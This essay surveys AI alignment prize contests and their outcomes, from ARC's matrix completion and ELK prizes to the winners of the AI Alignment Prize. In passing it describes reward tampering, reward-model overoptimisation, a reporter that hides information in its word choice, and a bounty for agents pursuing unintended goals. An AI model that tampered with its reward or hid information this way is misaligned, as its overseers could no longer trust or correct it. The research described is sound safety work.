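Both questions are about filling in the gaps in a table. For example, a table might list the correlations between four quantities, A, B, C and D. The correlation is 0.9 for A and B, B and C, and C and D, but −0.9 for A and D. The other two correlations are blank. No values for the blanks can make the table valid, because the three correlations of 0.9 force the correlation between A and D to be at least about 0.22.

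In mathematical terms, this table has no positive semidefinite (PSD) completion. A symmetric matrix *M* is PSD if *v*ᵀ*Mv* is at least zero for every vector *v*. For a table of correlations, this means that no weighted sum of the quantities has a negative variance. ARC's questions were:

- *Does a completion exist?* Given *m* entries of an *n* × *n* matrix, including the diagonal, can an algorithm tell in time Õ(*nm*) whether the matrix has a real, symmetric PSD completion?
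- *Can an algorithm find one quickly?* Given an *n* × *n* matrix *A* and a set of *m* = Ω(*n*) entries of *AA*ᵀ, can an algorithm find, in time Õ(*nm*), some PSD matrix that agrees with *AA*ᵀ in those entries?

Õ(*nm*) means proportional to *n* × *m*, apart from slowly growing factors, and Ω(*n*) means at least some fixed multiple of *n*. ARC allowed matrices that were slightly short of being PSD, with eigenvalues as low as −ε, but the running time could grow only slowly as ε shrank. For instance, reducing ε from a thousandth to a millionth could multiply the running time only by a fixed factor.

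In the second question, a completion exists because *AA*ᵀ is one, but the algorithm has to find one quickly. Each entry of *AA*ᵀ is a sum of *n* products, so calculating the *m* given entries takes about *nm* steps, and the algorithm must fill in the rest in roughly the same time. If *n* is 10,000 and *m* is 20,000, that is 200 million steps. Calculating the whole of *AA*ᵀ in the ordinary way takes about half a trillion steps, or 2,500 times as many.

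One reader found an easy solution for cases where the diagonal doesn't have to match. It is a sum of matrices, one for each given off-diagonal entry. Each matrix has the two-by-two block of *AA*ᵀ that contains the entry, and zeros everywhere else. These matrices are all PSD, so their sum is too. The sum matches the given off-diagonal entries, but its diagonal entries can be too large.

### Why ARC wanted an answer either way

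ARC was looking for "heuristic estimators", algorithms that would make a reasonable guess about a neural network from a few calculations and revise it as they did more. Suppose one layer of a network multiplies independent random inputs, each with a variance of 1, by a matrix *A*. The variance of a weighted sum of the outputs is then *v*ᵀ*AA*ᵀ*v*, where *v* lists the weights. ARC wanted an algorithm that could estimate this variance for any weights after calculating only *m* entries of *AA*ᵀ, and that never gave a negative estimate. This problem is closely related to finding a PSD completion.

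A fast algorithm would have suggested that such an estimator was possible, and a proof that no fast algorithm existed would have given ARC a reason to stop looking for the estimator. So ARC also offered the $5,000 for a proof that the problem was hard, based on any hardness assumption already in the literature. For the first question, it was enough to show that the task was at least as hard as multiplying two full matrices or testing whether a full matrix is PSD.

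In the discussion under *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, one reader said that the first question was very likely NP-hard, then withdrew the claim because the proof they had cited didn't cover the general case. Another reader got a wrong solution from GPT-4 and, after telling it to check for errors, got a reply that the problem was open.

Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos explained why the required precision was probably the obstacle. A natural way to complete a matrix is to fill every blank with zero. Whether the result is PSD depends on its smallest eigenvalue. One standard method for checking this repeatedly multiplies the matrix by a vector, which is fast when most entries are zero, but each extra digit of precision multiplies the number of rounds. Another method repeatedly squares the matrix, which gains precision much faster but fills in the zeros, so each round becomes slow. They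 stressed that this suggested the problem was hard but did not prove it.

Christiano came to strongly suspect that nobody could solve the first question at that precision. He said ARC would also pay for a weaker algorithm whose running time grew in proportion to 1/ε. But he didn't expect new entries to win and advised people not to start work.

Neither question had a complete solution when ARC closed the offer later that year. ARC made three partial awards of $500, according to its *Matrix completion prize results*. One went to Elad Hazan, a Princeton computer scientist, for solving a related problem and pointing ARC to a paper. Bagchi and Stavrianos won another for their analysis. The third went to Shalev Ben-David, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, for showing how to reduce the problem to calculating the gamma-2 norm.

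ARC concluded that the problems were hard and that it probably hadn't overlooked a simple solution. It stopped expecting an estimator whose guesses were non-negative for all weights at once. Instead, it would require a non-negative guess only for particular weights, after giving the estimator a proof that the variance for those weights couldn't be negative. ARC made this change partly because of the contest and partly because Eric Neyman, an ARC researcher, had proved that no fast estimator could meet a related requirement along with ARC's others unless P = PP, which most theorists think is false.

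### A scored contest and a refuted conjecture

The natural latents bounties were the clearest small offers for theorems in 2025 and 2026. ARC's next offer was much larger. By then ARC had adopted a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes as doing better than random sampling at understanding what neural networks do. Sampling is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1% chance of catching it.

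In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest company AIcrowd launched a contest for algorithms that estimate a network's average outputs from its weights. ARC explained in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the networks were random and untrained because good methods for trained ones are hard to design, even when the models are tiny. Each program had a fixed computing budget, and a computer scored its estimates against averages from a very large number of runs. Entrants could use language models without limit. The first phase offered $50,000 and the second $100,000.

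ARC most wanted methods that avoid sampling entirely and expected them to perform best, but the top-scoring methods in the first phase tended to be variations on sampling. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the organisers then made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to help a rival family of methods. They also banned any calculation that their operation counter couldn't measure. Besides the scored prizes, ARC offered $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method that it thought most improved understanding. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* leave those awards to its discretion. Entries closed on 17 October 2026.

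ARC had also spent about a person-year on a precise conjecture of its own. With random sampling, the average squared error after *t* samples is proportional to 1/*t*, so the sum of these errors over all *t* grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. ARC conjectured that "mechanistic" estimators, which use a computation's structure instead of sampling it, could always keep the corresponding sum finite. It found estimators that did so for several problems, including one about the fraction of solutions to a random logic puzzle.

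Just as ARC was about to release its paper, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a formal version of the general conjecture. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that they verified the counterexample in Lean. They call spending a person-year on the problem a strategic mistake, mainly because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a problem. At $10,000 a month, the work cost $120,000, or 24 times what ARC had offered for a matrix question.

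ARC had been interested in the conjecture because "mechanistic" has only an informal definition. If mechanistic estimators could always beat sampling in this way, researchers might have found them by searching for any estimator that did. But some methods that only spread their samples more evenly than random sampling does also meet this standard. Even a proof would therefore have given ARC only an imperfect substitute for what it wanted, and the refutation only slightly lowered its confidence in its wider research agenda.

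### Outside entrants and checking

Many entrants to the 2018 and 2019 offers already worked on alignment. Wei Dai won money in both and from the AI Alignment Prize in between, and Christiano, who had funded two of those three offers, won $50 in the third. Entrants had to understand Christiano's scheme or Armstrong's Oracles to say anything useful. The matrix questions reached specialists such as Hazan and Ben-David, as well as people who tried them for a couple of hours. Anyone who could write a program could enter the scored contest. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey by an entrant, covers 14 write-ups in its August update alone.

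Checking entries became easier as the questions became more precise. Armstrong couldn't test the winning questions on a real Oracle, and only Christiano could say which objections had persuaded him. For the matrix questions, ARC expected a correct solution to be about as easy to verify as a paper at a leading computer science conference, though it warned that it might reject solutions it couldn't understand. In the scored contest, people mainly had to check for cheating and judge entries for the idea prizes.

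The most accessible questions were also further from ARC's main concerns. When ARC launched the 2026 contest, it described its earlier prize problems as either more educational or less central to its agenda. A fast algorithm for the matrix questions would have helped preserve one desirable property of an estimator that ARC had not yet designed, whereas a fatal objection to iterated amplification could have saved Christiano years of work.

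## Judging, partial credit and changes to the question

An entry that won one alignment contest could easily have lost another, because the organisers chose winners in very different ways.

### Four ways to decide who gets paid

In the AI Alignment Prize, Mowshowitz and Slepnev judged entries by their own taste. Judges with that much freedom can pay for one good idea inside a poor proposal, as these two did with John Maxwell's entry. But they have to do all the reading themselves, since nobody else can apply their taste. Entrants can't tell beforehand what will win, and they learn little from losing.

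A rubric lets organisers delegate some of the reading, as AI Alignment Awards planned to do with students. It also favours entries that do fairly well on every criterion. Under that contest's original marking scheme, a complete solution to the shutdown problem that never discussed its own limitations would have scored at most 75 out of 100, below the pass mark of 85.

In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, used written criteria to judge very open-ended entries. It wanted examples of AI agents pursuing goals that nobody had intended. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) lists eight unweighted criteria, including novelty, plausibility and "viral potential". An AI agent ran each of the 295 submissions, and a language model searched the logs for genuine misalignment. People then picked the nine cases they found most compelling, so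 the last step was again a matter of taste. Entrants could keep revising a submission until it met the criteria, one of which was that the misbehaviour should be spontaneous. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from finding unprompted misbehaviour in the wild.

Under ALTER's threshold of 12 points out of 16, an entry that all four judges scored 3 could have won. An entry that two judges scored 4 and two scored 1 would have lost with 10, even if the two who scored it 4 were right. The threshold protects a funder from paying for the best of a poor set, but it takes up four experts' time and leaves borderline entries to luck. If each judge is equally likely to give an entry 2, 3 or 4, the entry will miss the threshold 38% of the time.

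A mathematical condition, as in the natural latents bounties, removes most of this luck. The sponsor has to check a proof, or have a computer check it, and then decide whether a bound somewhat worse than the one requested is good enough. The main danger is that the sponsor writes a condition that a solver can meet exactly without giving the sponsor anything useful.

### Paying for a new counterexample

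The fullest attempt to pay for progress on an unsolved alignment problem was ARC's 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem. A model may have information that something has gone wrong even though the cameras show that all is well, and people need a way to get it to report that information.

*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* uses the usual example of an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor works out what will happen next, and its reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers people's questions. Developers want the reporter to translate what the predictor has worked out, but it might learn to give whatever answer a person watching video of the vault would believe. The two kinds of reporter give the same answers whenever the video is accurate. If a robber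 takes the diamond and makes the camera show it still in place, only the first kind reveals the theft.

Entrants had to propose a way of training the honest reporter. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had published a list of counterexamples, which are conceivable situations where a training method would produce the wrong reporter. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any proposal that none of these counterexamples defeated, even if ARC could defeat it with a new one. It offered $50,000 for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or required a new idea to defeat.

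For example, some entries suggested rewarding the reporter for varied answers, since a dishonest reporter gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or only looks safe. But a reporter could earn that reward by choosing at random among all the stories that fit the video. ARC had already listed this strategy, so the best of these entries got an honourable mention, worth $1,000.

Others suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI system with some task. A reporter could cheat by hiding information in its choice of words. ARC thought this was essentially always possible, and again gave only honourable mentions. It paid full prizes to some entrants who blocked this kind of cheating, for instance by asking only questions with a few possible answers. To defeat their proposals, ARC had to imagine a reporter that hides information in made-up details nobody can check,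 such as events on the far side of the moon, which it counted as a substantial extra assumption.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions. The awards totalled $274,000. The full prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won $50,000. In an early round of judging, the center gave a total of $70,000 to eight of 25 entrants.

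ARC's researchers received more good entries than they expected, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them. But most entries explored approaches that ARC had also considered, and ARC concluded that it had underestimated how much people's proposals would converge. The proposals may have converged partly because the entrants had all studied the same report, which described ARC's own failed strategies.

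Judging the 197 proposals would have taken one person about two and a half months if ARC spent two hours finding a specific flaw in each. ARC admitted that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, that its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it had no time to correct its mistakes. It also warned that failing to win did not consistently indicate an entry's value.

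The test also got harder as the contest went on. When several people sent similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea with a counterexample, and later entries had to handle that counterexample too. A proposal that could have won in January might therefore not have won in February. This gave people a reason to enter early, whereas the AI Alignment Prize had given them a reason to wait and learn from others.

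### What partial credit does to a solver's plans

ARC's later matrix questions offered $5,000 for a full answer and awards of $500 for partial progress. Suppose a week's work on one of them has a 1% chance of producing a full answer and a 20% chance of producing a useful partial one. The solver's expected payment for the week is $50 if the sponsor pays only for full answers and $150 if it also pays for partial ones, so most of the financial incentive comes from partial credit.

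Partial awards can backfire. If the solver could spend the week on something easier, with a 50% chance of a $500 partial award and no chance of a full answer, they could expect to earn $250. The sponsor would then be paying people to avoid the main problem. To prevent this, a sponsor can limit partial awards to results that would help the next person who attempts the full problem. ARC's rule for the ELK contest came close to this, because each new counterexample showed later entrants what to avoid.

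Small awards can also keep newcomers interested. In the discussion under *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winner who had been on LessWrong for about a month said the award made them want to try harder.

### The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven famous problems. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a complete solution. The solution must normally have appeared in a refereed publication of worldwide repute, at least two years must have passed since then, and mathematicians must generally have accepted it. The institute takes no direct submissions and doesn't explain its decisions. It can divide a prize among several solvers or give a share to someone whose earlier insights were crucial.

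A waiting period would have helped protect the natural latents bounty against false proofs. Wentworth and Lorell believed the false proof of August 2025 for nearly two months, so they would presumably have paid the $500 if a stranger had sent it to them. But few people would work for $500 that might arrive in two years. Waiting also helps only if somebody reads the proof in the meantime. The institute can count on this because a plausible solution to one of its problems would be "effectively unmissable", whereas most results in alignment theory are very easy to miss.

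Rules that allow shared credit don't prevent disputes over it. Grigori Perelman turned down the $1 million prize for proving the Poincaré conjecture. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), he objected that the Clay Institute had left out Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and said that it would not seek the prize. Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) reports that the institute will consider whether the solution depends crucially on earlier findings, so other mathematicians could still have a claim.

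The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called the institute's process "deliberately unhurried". The institute has kept to that view since a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced in November. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) explains that the rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. By that standard, Lorell's theorem on natural latents is only half finished, because nobody has explained the result that a computer confirmed.

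### How experts score unfamiliar ideas

Unless a computer can check the answer, a prize depends on judges who can recognise a good idea that is new to them. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, using a competition at an American medical school for research proposals on hormone-related disease. The 12 best proposals won $2,500 each, about the size of many alignment prizes. Each of 142 evaluators scored 15 randomly chosen proposals out of 150, on a scale from 1 to 10, without seeing the authors' names.

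Evaluators who had published on the disease scored proposals 0.37 points lower, on average, than other evaluators did. The researchers also compared each proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers. Scores were about 0.9 to 1.1 points higher for the most distant match than for the closest. This is a large effect, because the standard deviation of the scores was only 1.7 points after allowing for differences between proposals and between evaluators. Since the assignment was random, closeness probably caused the lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more faults.

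Severe judges do little harm if they only rank entries and are equally severe with all of them. Severity matters more when entries must reach a threshold. If the same gap held on ALTER's scale, four judges who worked on exactly the entry's topic would score it 1.5 to 2 points lower, out of 16, than four judges from distant fields. Two of ALTER's four judges had developed much of the theory.

The researchers measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. After allowing for other differences, they found that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel. Nearly all of this penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals, and a little novelty raised scores.

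This evidence is weaker than the evidence on expertise, because nobody can assign novelty at random. Without the statistical adjustments, the penalty was only 0.25 points and not clearly different from zero. The researchers also could not rule out that the most novel proposals were worse. In an earlier version of the study, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues found that doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of the penalty.

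The evaluators also disagreed a great deal. Differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores, so the correlation between one evaluator's score and a proposal's average was about 0.5. When the researchers ranked the proposals using only scores from the evaluators closest to each topic, proposals moved by an average of 32 places. With 12 winners out of 150, a move of that size can easily change whether a proposal wins.

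### Judges who share the funder's assumptions

These experts judged work close to their own more harshly, which is some evidence against the fear that judges reward their own school of thought. But they didn't know who had written what, and they weren't spending their own money. Alignment theory is such a small field that a judge can probably guess who wrote many of the entries, even with the names removed.

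Shared assumptions can also affect a contest before anyone enters. *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* discusses a contest that paid for criticism of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It argues that the wording of the criteria encouraged people to stay within the movement's way of thinking and soften their criticism, although the organisers probably didn't intend this. If so, fair judging can't solve the problem, because the most fundamental criticisms are never submitted.

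Sometimes a funder's own opinion is the right standard. Open Philanthropy received 135 entries to its contest for essays that might change its views on AI, and only Open Philanthropy could tell whether an essay had done so. The same was true of Christiano's prize for objections to his approach. A funder's opinion is a less suitable standard when the aim is to solve a problem, because an entrant can be right and still fail to persuade the judges.

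For the ELK contest, ARC dealt with this by stating its assumptions. It listed nine features of the hardest cases and let entrants argue that some of them were impossible or contradicted each other. It also said that it doubted collecting better training data would be enough to solve the problem, and that it would hold such proposals to a higher standard. People who disagreed could see what they had to argue against. But someone who thought these cases were possible and would never come up in practice couldn't enter that argument, even though ARC itself wasn't sure the cases would come up.

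### When the question changes

Judges sometimes pay for the answer to a different question. AI Alignment Awards gave one of the shutdown contest's $6,000 prizes to the paper by Perez and colleagues about testing language models. The shutdown question didn't mention detection, although the organization's other contest had asked how to "prevent or detect" goal misgeneralization.

In comments that AI Alignment Awards published with the results, Richard Ngo praised the tests for providing useful data. He also thought it important to understand how a model's size and its training on human feedback affect its traits. These are good reasons to value the paper, but they would apply in almost any contest about language models. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules would exclude such a paper because they require a solution to address the official question, not just a closely related one.

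The award was not necessarily a mistake, because the contest's marking scheme allowed for entries that advanced alignment in other ways, and people who can't measure resistance to shutdown will struggle to tell whether they have removed it. But $6,000 of the $39,000 the contest paid in final prizes for work on shutdown went to a way of looking for the problem.

The natural latents conjecture changed between the $500 offer and the accepted proof. The offer bounded each of three errors separately, while Lorell's theorem bounds their sum. This makes little difference, because it changes the bound by at most a factor of three. It matters only to someone who needs the stronger conjecture, which turned out to be false.

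The second change, to the error bound, is much bigger. Wentworth and Lorell had asked for a deterministic latent with at most two or three times the original error, but the best bound anyone has announced is 288 times. The version they hoped for is still open, although people now describe the conjecture as proved.

One way to judge a changed question is to check whether its answer also answers the original question, and how much weaker the result is. Lorell's theorem answers the original question, but with a bound about 100 times too loose. The paper on language models leaves its original question unanswered, because no number of tests will show how to build an agent that accepts shutdown.

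The reason for changing a question also matters. Each time ARC published a new counterexample, it made the ELK question harder, but everyone could see why a whole family of methods had failed, which was progress even when nobody won a large prize. If a sponsor makes a question easier because no answers have come in, the change may only hide the failure. If the question was vague from the start, nobody can show that it has changed.

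For most of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems, a counterexample that settles the question can win the full $1 million. If the problem remains open after someone rewords it or removes a special case, the institute can give whoever found the counterexample a small award from other funds and keep the $1 million prize on offer. Alignment sponsors could likewise pay for useful related work out of separate money and leave the original offer open. The $500 for natural latents would then still be available to someone who can prove a factor of three or show that it is impossible.

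## Which other winning entries were built on

The AI Alignment Prize and AI Alignment Awards made 22 main awards besides those to Thornley and Snyder. Some of the winning entries developed into published research, and others had little visible influence.

### Four levels of uptake

The later history of an entry can reach one of four levels:

- *No visible follow-up.* No later work draws on the entry.
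- *Continued by the author.* The winner developed the idea further, but other people did not.
- *Cited by others.* Other people mention the entry, but their own work would be much the same without it.
- *Relied on by others.* Someone else uses a result, method, definition or dataset from the entry, and would have had to do something different without it.

The lowest level is the hardest to establish, because people often pick up an idea from a blog post without citing it. Citation counts are also incomplete. Scopus, a large index of academic publications, covers journals and conferences but not the LessWrong discussions where most of these entries appeared.

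### Goodhart's law and reward models

Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* has the clearest record of later work building on it. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it, and Garrabrant separated four ways this can happen.

- *Regressional.* Height is only part of what makes a good player, so the tallest applicant is probably not the best one.
- *Extremal.* The very tallest people may owe their height to an illness and be unable to run.
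- *Causal.* The coach gives everyone thicker soles, which adds to their height but not their skill.
- *Adversarial.* Applicants who want a place put the thicker soles in themselves.

David Manheim, who later founded ALTER, helped turn the post into a paper, as Garrabrant explained in MIRI's *New paper* (2018). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a simple model of each type and divides most types further. For instance, extremal failures can happen because someone learned too simple a rule from ordinary cases, or because the world works differently at the extremes. Manheim had wanted to clear up a confusion between the causal and adversarial types. He and Garrabrant left AI-specific points out of the paper, partly because they found it hard to agree on them.

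Many later papers only mention the taxonomy. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four types as earlier work, then turns to its own case studies, which don't depend on them. OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton made more use of the taxonomy in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They studied reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers people will prefer. A developer can use a reward model's scores to improve a language model, but optimising too hard for those scores makes its answers worse.

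Gao and colleagues needed to know the true quality of a huge number of answers, and asking people would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of human judgement. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then selected answers that the small models scored highly and scored those answers with the large model.

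One way to select answers is to generate *n* of them and keep the one the small model scores highest. The true quality of the chosen answer followed the formula

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved the language model from its original behaviour, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. Quality peaks when *d* is *α*/2*β*. At twice that distance, all the improvement has gone. The distance grows slowly, from about 2.4 for 1,000 answers to 3.2 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

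Gao and colleagues used the taxonomy to explain the two parts of the formula. Suppose a small model's score is the true quality plus random noise, which is the regressional case. If the noise follows a bell curve and varies as much as the quality does, an answer that scores four points above average is on average only two points better. The true quality rises half as fast as the score, but it never falls. Since the measured quality did fall, something besides this kind of noise must have caused the drop. They attributed it, and therefore *β*, mainly to the extremal type. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then reward answers that are far too long.

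A common remedy is to pause periodically and train a new reward model on fresh human judgements. For a second training method, reinforcement learning, they calculated that doing this *k* times adds *βd* log *k* to the final quality. The gain depends on *β* and does not change the *α* term. If their reading is right, fresh judgements help against extremal errors but not regressional ones.

The entry therefore reaches the top level, but only for the interpretation of the results. Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trying different curves, and would have got the same measurements if Garrabrant had never written the post. In the discussion under their summary, *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, one of the team agreed that only part of the regressional type could be cleanly separated and that the rest was "a bit blurry". The team also left out the adversarial type because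 they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, an assumption that would be much riskier for the models of 2026.

The experimental result has since spread further than the four types. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches it as an example of Goodhart's law in general. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reproduces the effect by comparing two ways of selecting the best of many candidates. When the researchers checked candidates by running them, the true score rose steadily to 0.83. When a trained model checked them instead, the true score peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while the scores the model gave kept rising.

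Theorists still argue about the definitions. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* suggests that the regressional type may just be the error anyone should expect from an imperfect measure, whereas people usually mention Goodhart's law when something goes unexpectedly wrong. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) says that Manheim and Garrabrant separated the cases but did not fully formalise the problem. It builds on newer work showing that the outcome can depend on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme successes. For example, if a bug occasionally awards a million points, the highest scores will all come from the bug, and choosing among them won't improve quality. Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020) discusses how to design measures that are harder to distort.

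### Surrogate goals

Tobias Baumann's $2,000 entry proposed giving an AI system an unimportant extra goal. Suppose a system negotiates for Ann, and a blackmailer threatens to burn down her house. If the system values a plastic gnome in her garden as much as the house, the blackmailer can threaten the gnome with the same effect, and Ann loses only the gnome if the negotiations fail.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2021) developed a general theory of such arrangements in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their setup, people each send a representative to play a game and can agree to change the representatives' instructions. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if it guarantees that everyone does at least as well as under the original instructions, even though nobody knows how the representatives would have played. Ann and the blackmailer only have to agree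 that the gnome version is no worse for either of them, even if they disagree about who would have won the original confrontation.

This counts as use by other people, though not by strangers, since Oesterheld and Baumann were at the same research institute when both won awards in the first round. Oesterheld's own entry was about which theories of rational choice AI systems would end up following. He also continued that work in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), with James Bell, Linda Linsefors and Joar Skalse. The paper is about what agents learn when their surroundings can predict how they will behave.

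### Side effects

Alexander Turner's $7,500 entry led to a series of experiments and then to a change of mind. It proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an agent for changing what it can achieve. The agent has a list of extra goals, which can be random. Before acting, it compares estimates of how well it could achieve each goal after the action and after doing nothing. Researchers call these estimates Q-values, according to a 2021 episode of the podcast AXRP on which Turner discussed the method.

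Suppose an agent has three extra goals and could currently score 10, 8 and 6 points on them. Pushing a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out again, would reduce the second score to 3. The agent would then receive a penalty proportional to the five lost points, without the designer having to tell it that crates matter. Walking round the crate leaves all three scores unchanged, so it adds no penalty.

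Turner first tested AUP on small grids with a crate, a vase, a moving person and an off switch. In 2020 Turner and others tried it in a larger game, where the agent had to destroy red dots without disturbing fragile green patterns. Nobody told the agent to protect the patterns, but preserving its ability to achieve a single random goal was enough to make it careful.

These were good results, but Turner called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment" in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* and regretted not having stopped this line of work much earlier. A commenter who had also worked on side effects agreed that the research had been useful mainly for clearing up confusion, and had also stopped working on it. By October 2024 Turner thought that AUP might one day help agents built on language models to check with people before doing anything drastic, though telling the agents to check might also be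 enough.

Turner's next project, on why agents might seek power, used a closely related quantity to measure an agent's power: its average ability to achieve different goals. The commenter often recommended the resulting paper to colleagues at DeepMind because they took a formal conference paper more seriously than older, informal arguments. Turner has since thought about retracting the paper because he worried that it misleads people about how trained systems behave.

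Researchers still use AUP. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority: obedience, keeping the off switch available, truthfulness, a version of AUP, and the agent's actual task. This counts as a success if the measure is uptake, though AUP's inventor doubts that it matters.

### Tampering with rewards

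*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), the 67-page paper that won first prize in the second round, also has a successor that other people use. In the winning paper, Everitt and Hutter sorted the ways an agent's goals can go wrong by where its reward comes from. Designers can program the reward in advance, a person can hand it out, or the agent can learn it from people.

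They defined misalignment as the average difference between how the agent and its designer value what the agent actually does. A reader of the winning draft pointed out that this difference can be zero for the agent's current behaviour even if the agent would prefer to behave differently. For example, a robot cleaner and its owner might agree about everything in the living room, where the cleaner has spent all its time, but disagree completely about the kitchen. Everitt thanked the reader and promised an updated draft.

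The updated report carries a note that *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) supersedes it. The newer paper focuses on agents that find shortcuts to their reward, and uses diagrams of cause and effect to analyse them. *Synthese* published a version under the same title with two more authors (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021). It distinguishes two kinds of tampering. The cleaner could rewrite the rule that gives it points for a clean floor, or it could stick a photograph of a clean floor over its camera. Everitt and colleagues describe design principles that, together, can remove an agent's reason to do either. By April 2026 Scopus had counted 50 citations of the paper.

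At least one other group has built experiments on this work. In 2023, Nilsen, Nygaard and Ellefsen tested evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by selection, in *Reward tampering and evolutionary computation*. One of their test problems, in which an agent should collect diamonds and not rocks, came from the reward tampering papers. Algorithms that looked for many different kinds of behaviour avoided tampering best. Human expertise made the safe solutions better and more certain, but the algorithms could find some safe solutions with very little of it.

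### Agents inside the world, and people who can say stop

*Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Its 2019 paper version uses the four types of Goodhart's law to explain how an agent can make a small mistake in its goal much worse. It treats the regressional type as the easiest to deal with, because an agent can correct for noise it knows about. The extremal type is more frightening, because an agent may behave well until it becomes more capable and then change suddenly. Garrabrant co-wrote both pieces, so he was continuing his own work. Outside the original group, Meulemans and colleagues (2025) study embedded agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, where each agent has to predict its own actions as well as those of the others.

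Ryan Carey's 2018 entry looked for ways to repair one approach to corrigibility. Five years later, in *Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms*, he and Tom Everitt set out a different standard for shutdown, which Carey had outlined below AI Alignment Awards' announcement of its results. Researchers had usually required that an agent not manipulate the people in charge of it, but an agent that manipulates nobody might still do great harm because its owner doesn't know what it is doing. Carey and Everitt proved that if people can't tell when to stop an agent, or the agent disobeys them, there are always some human goals it could set back by any amount.

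Less later work has built on the five other 2023 winners. Paul de Font-Reaulx returned to his argument about predicting human values in a paper two years later. Other people have made much more use of the language model tests by Perez and colleagues, which anyone can download. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) took several test sets from that collection for *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* and used them to find patterns inside a model that make it express more or less of a trait, such as a wish to survive. Turner, who had stopped working on side effects by then, was a co-author.

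### All 22 awards

| Winner | Award | Entry | Highest level | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant | $5,000 | *Goodhart Taxonomy* | Relied on by others | Gao and colleagues, 2022 |
| Baumann | $2,000 | Surrogate goals | Relied on by others | Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021 |
| Kosoy | $2,000 | Agents that learn goals from each other | Continued by the author | Research on traps in the learning-theoretic agenda |
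| Maxwell | $2,000 | Design for a safe AI system | Unclear | |
| Mennen | $2,000 | Legibility and simple agents | Unclear | |
| Oesterheld | $2,000 | Theories of choice in AI designs | Continued by the author | Paper with Bell and others, 2021 |
| Everitt and Hutter | $5,000 | Sources of misalignment | Relied on by others | Nilsen and colleagues, 2023; 50 Scopus citations of the successor paper by April 2026 |
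| Garrabrant | $4,000 | Four short posts | Unclear | |
| Armstrong | $3,000 | Under-defined human values | Continued by the author | Research agenda, 2019 |
| Kosoy | $2,000 | Avoiding extreme optimisation | Unclear | |
| Zhu | $1,000 | Framings of alignment problems | Unclear | |
| Kosoy | $7,500 | Learning-theoretic agenda | Relied on by others | Agent built by an outside team, 2026 |
| Turner | $2,500 | Approved kinds of change | Continued by the author | Replaced by AUP |
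| Turner | $7,500 | AUP | Relied on by others | Nayebi, 2025 |
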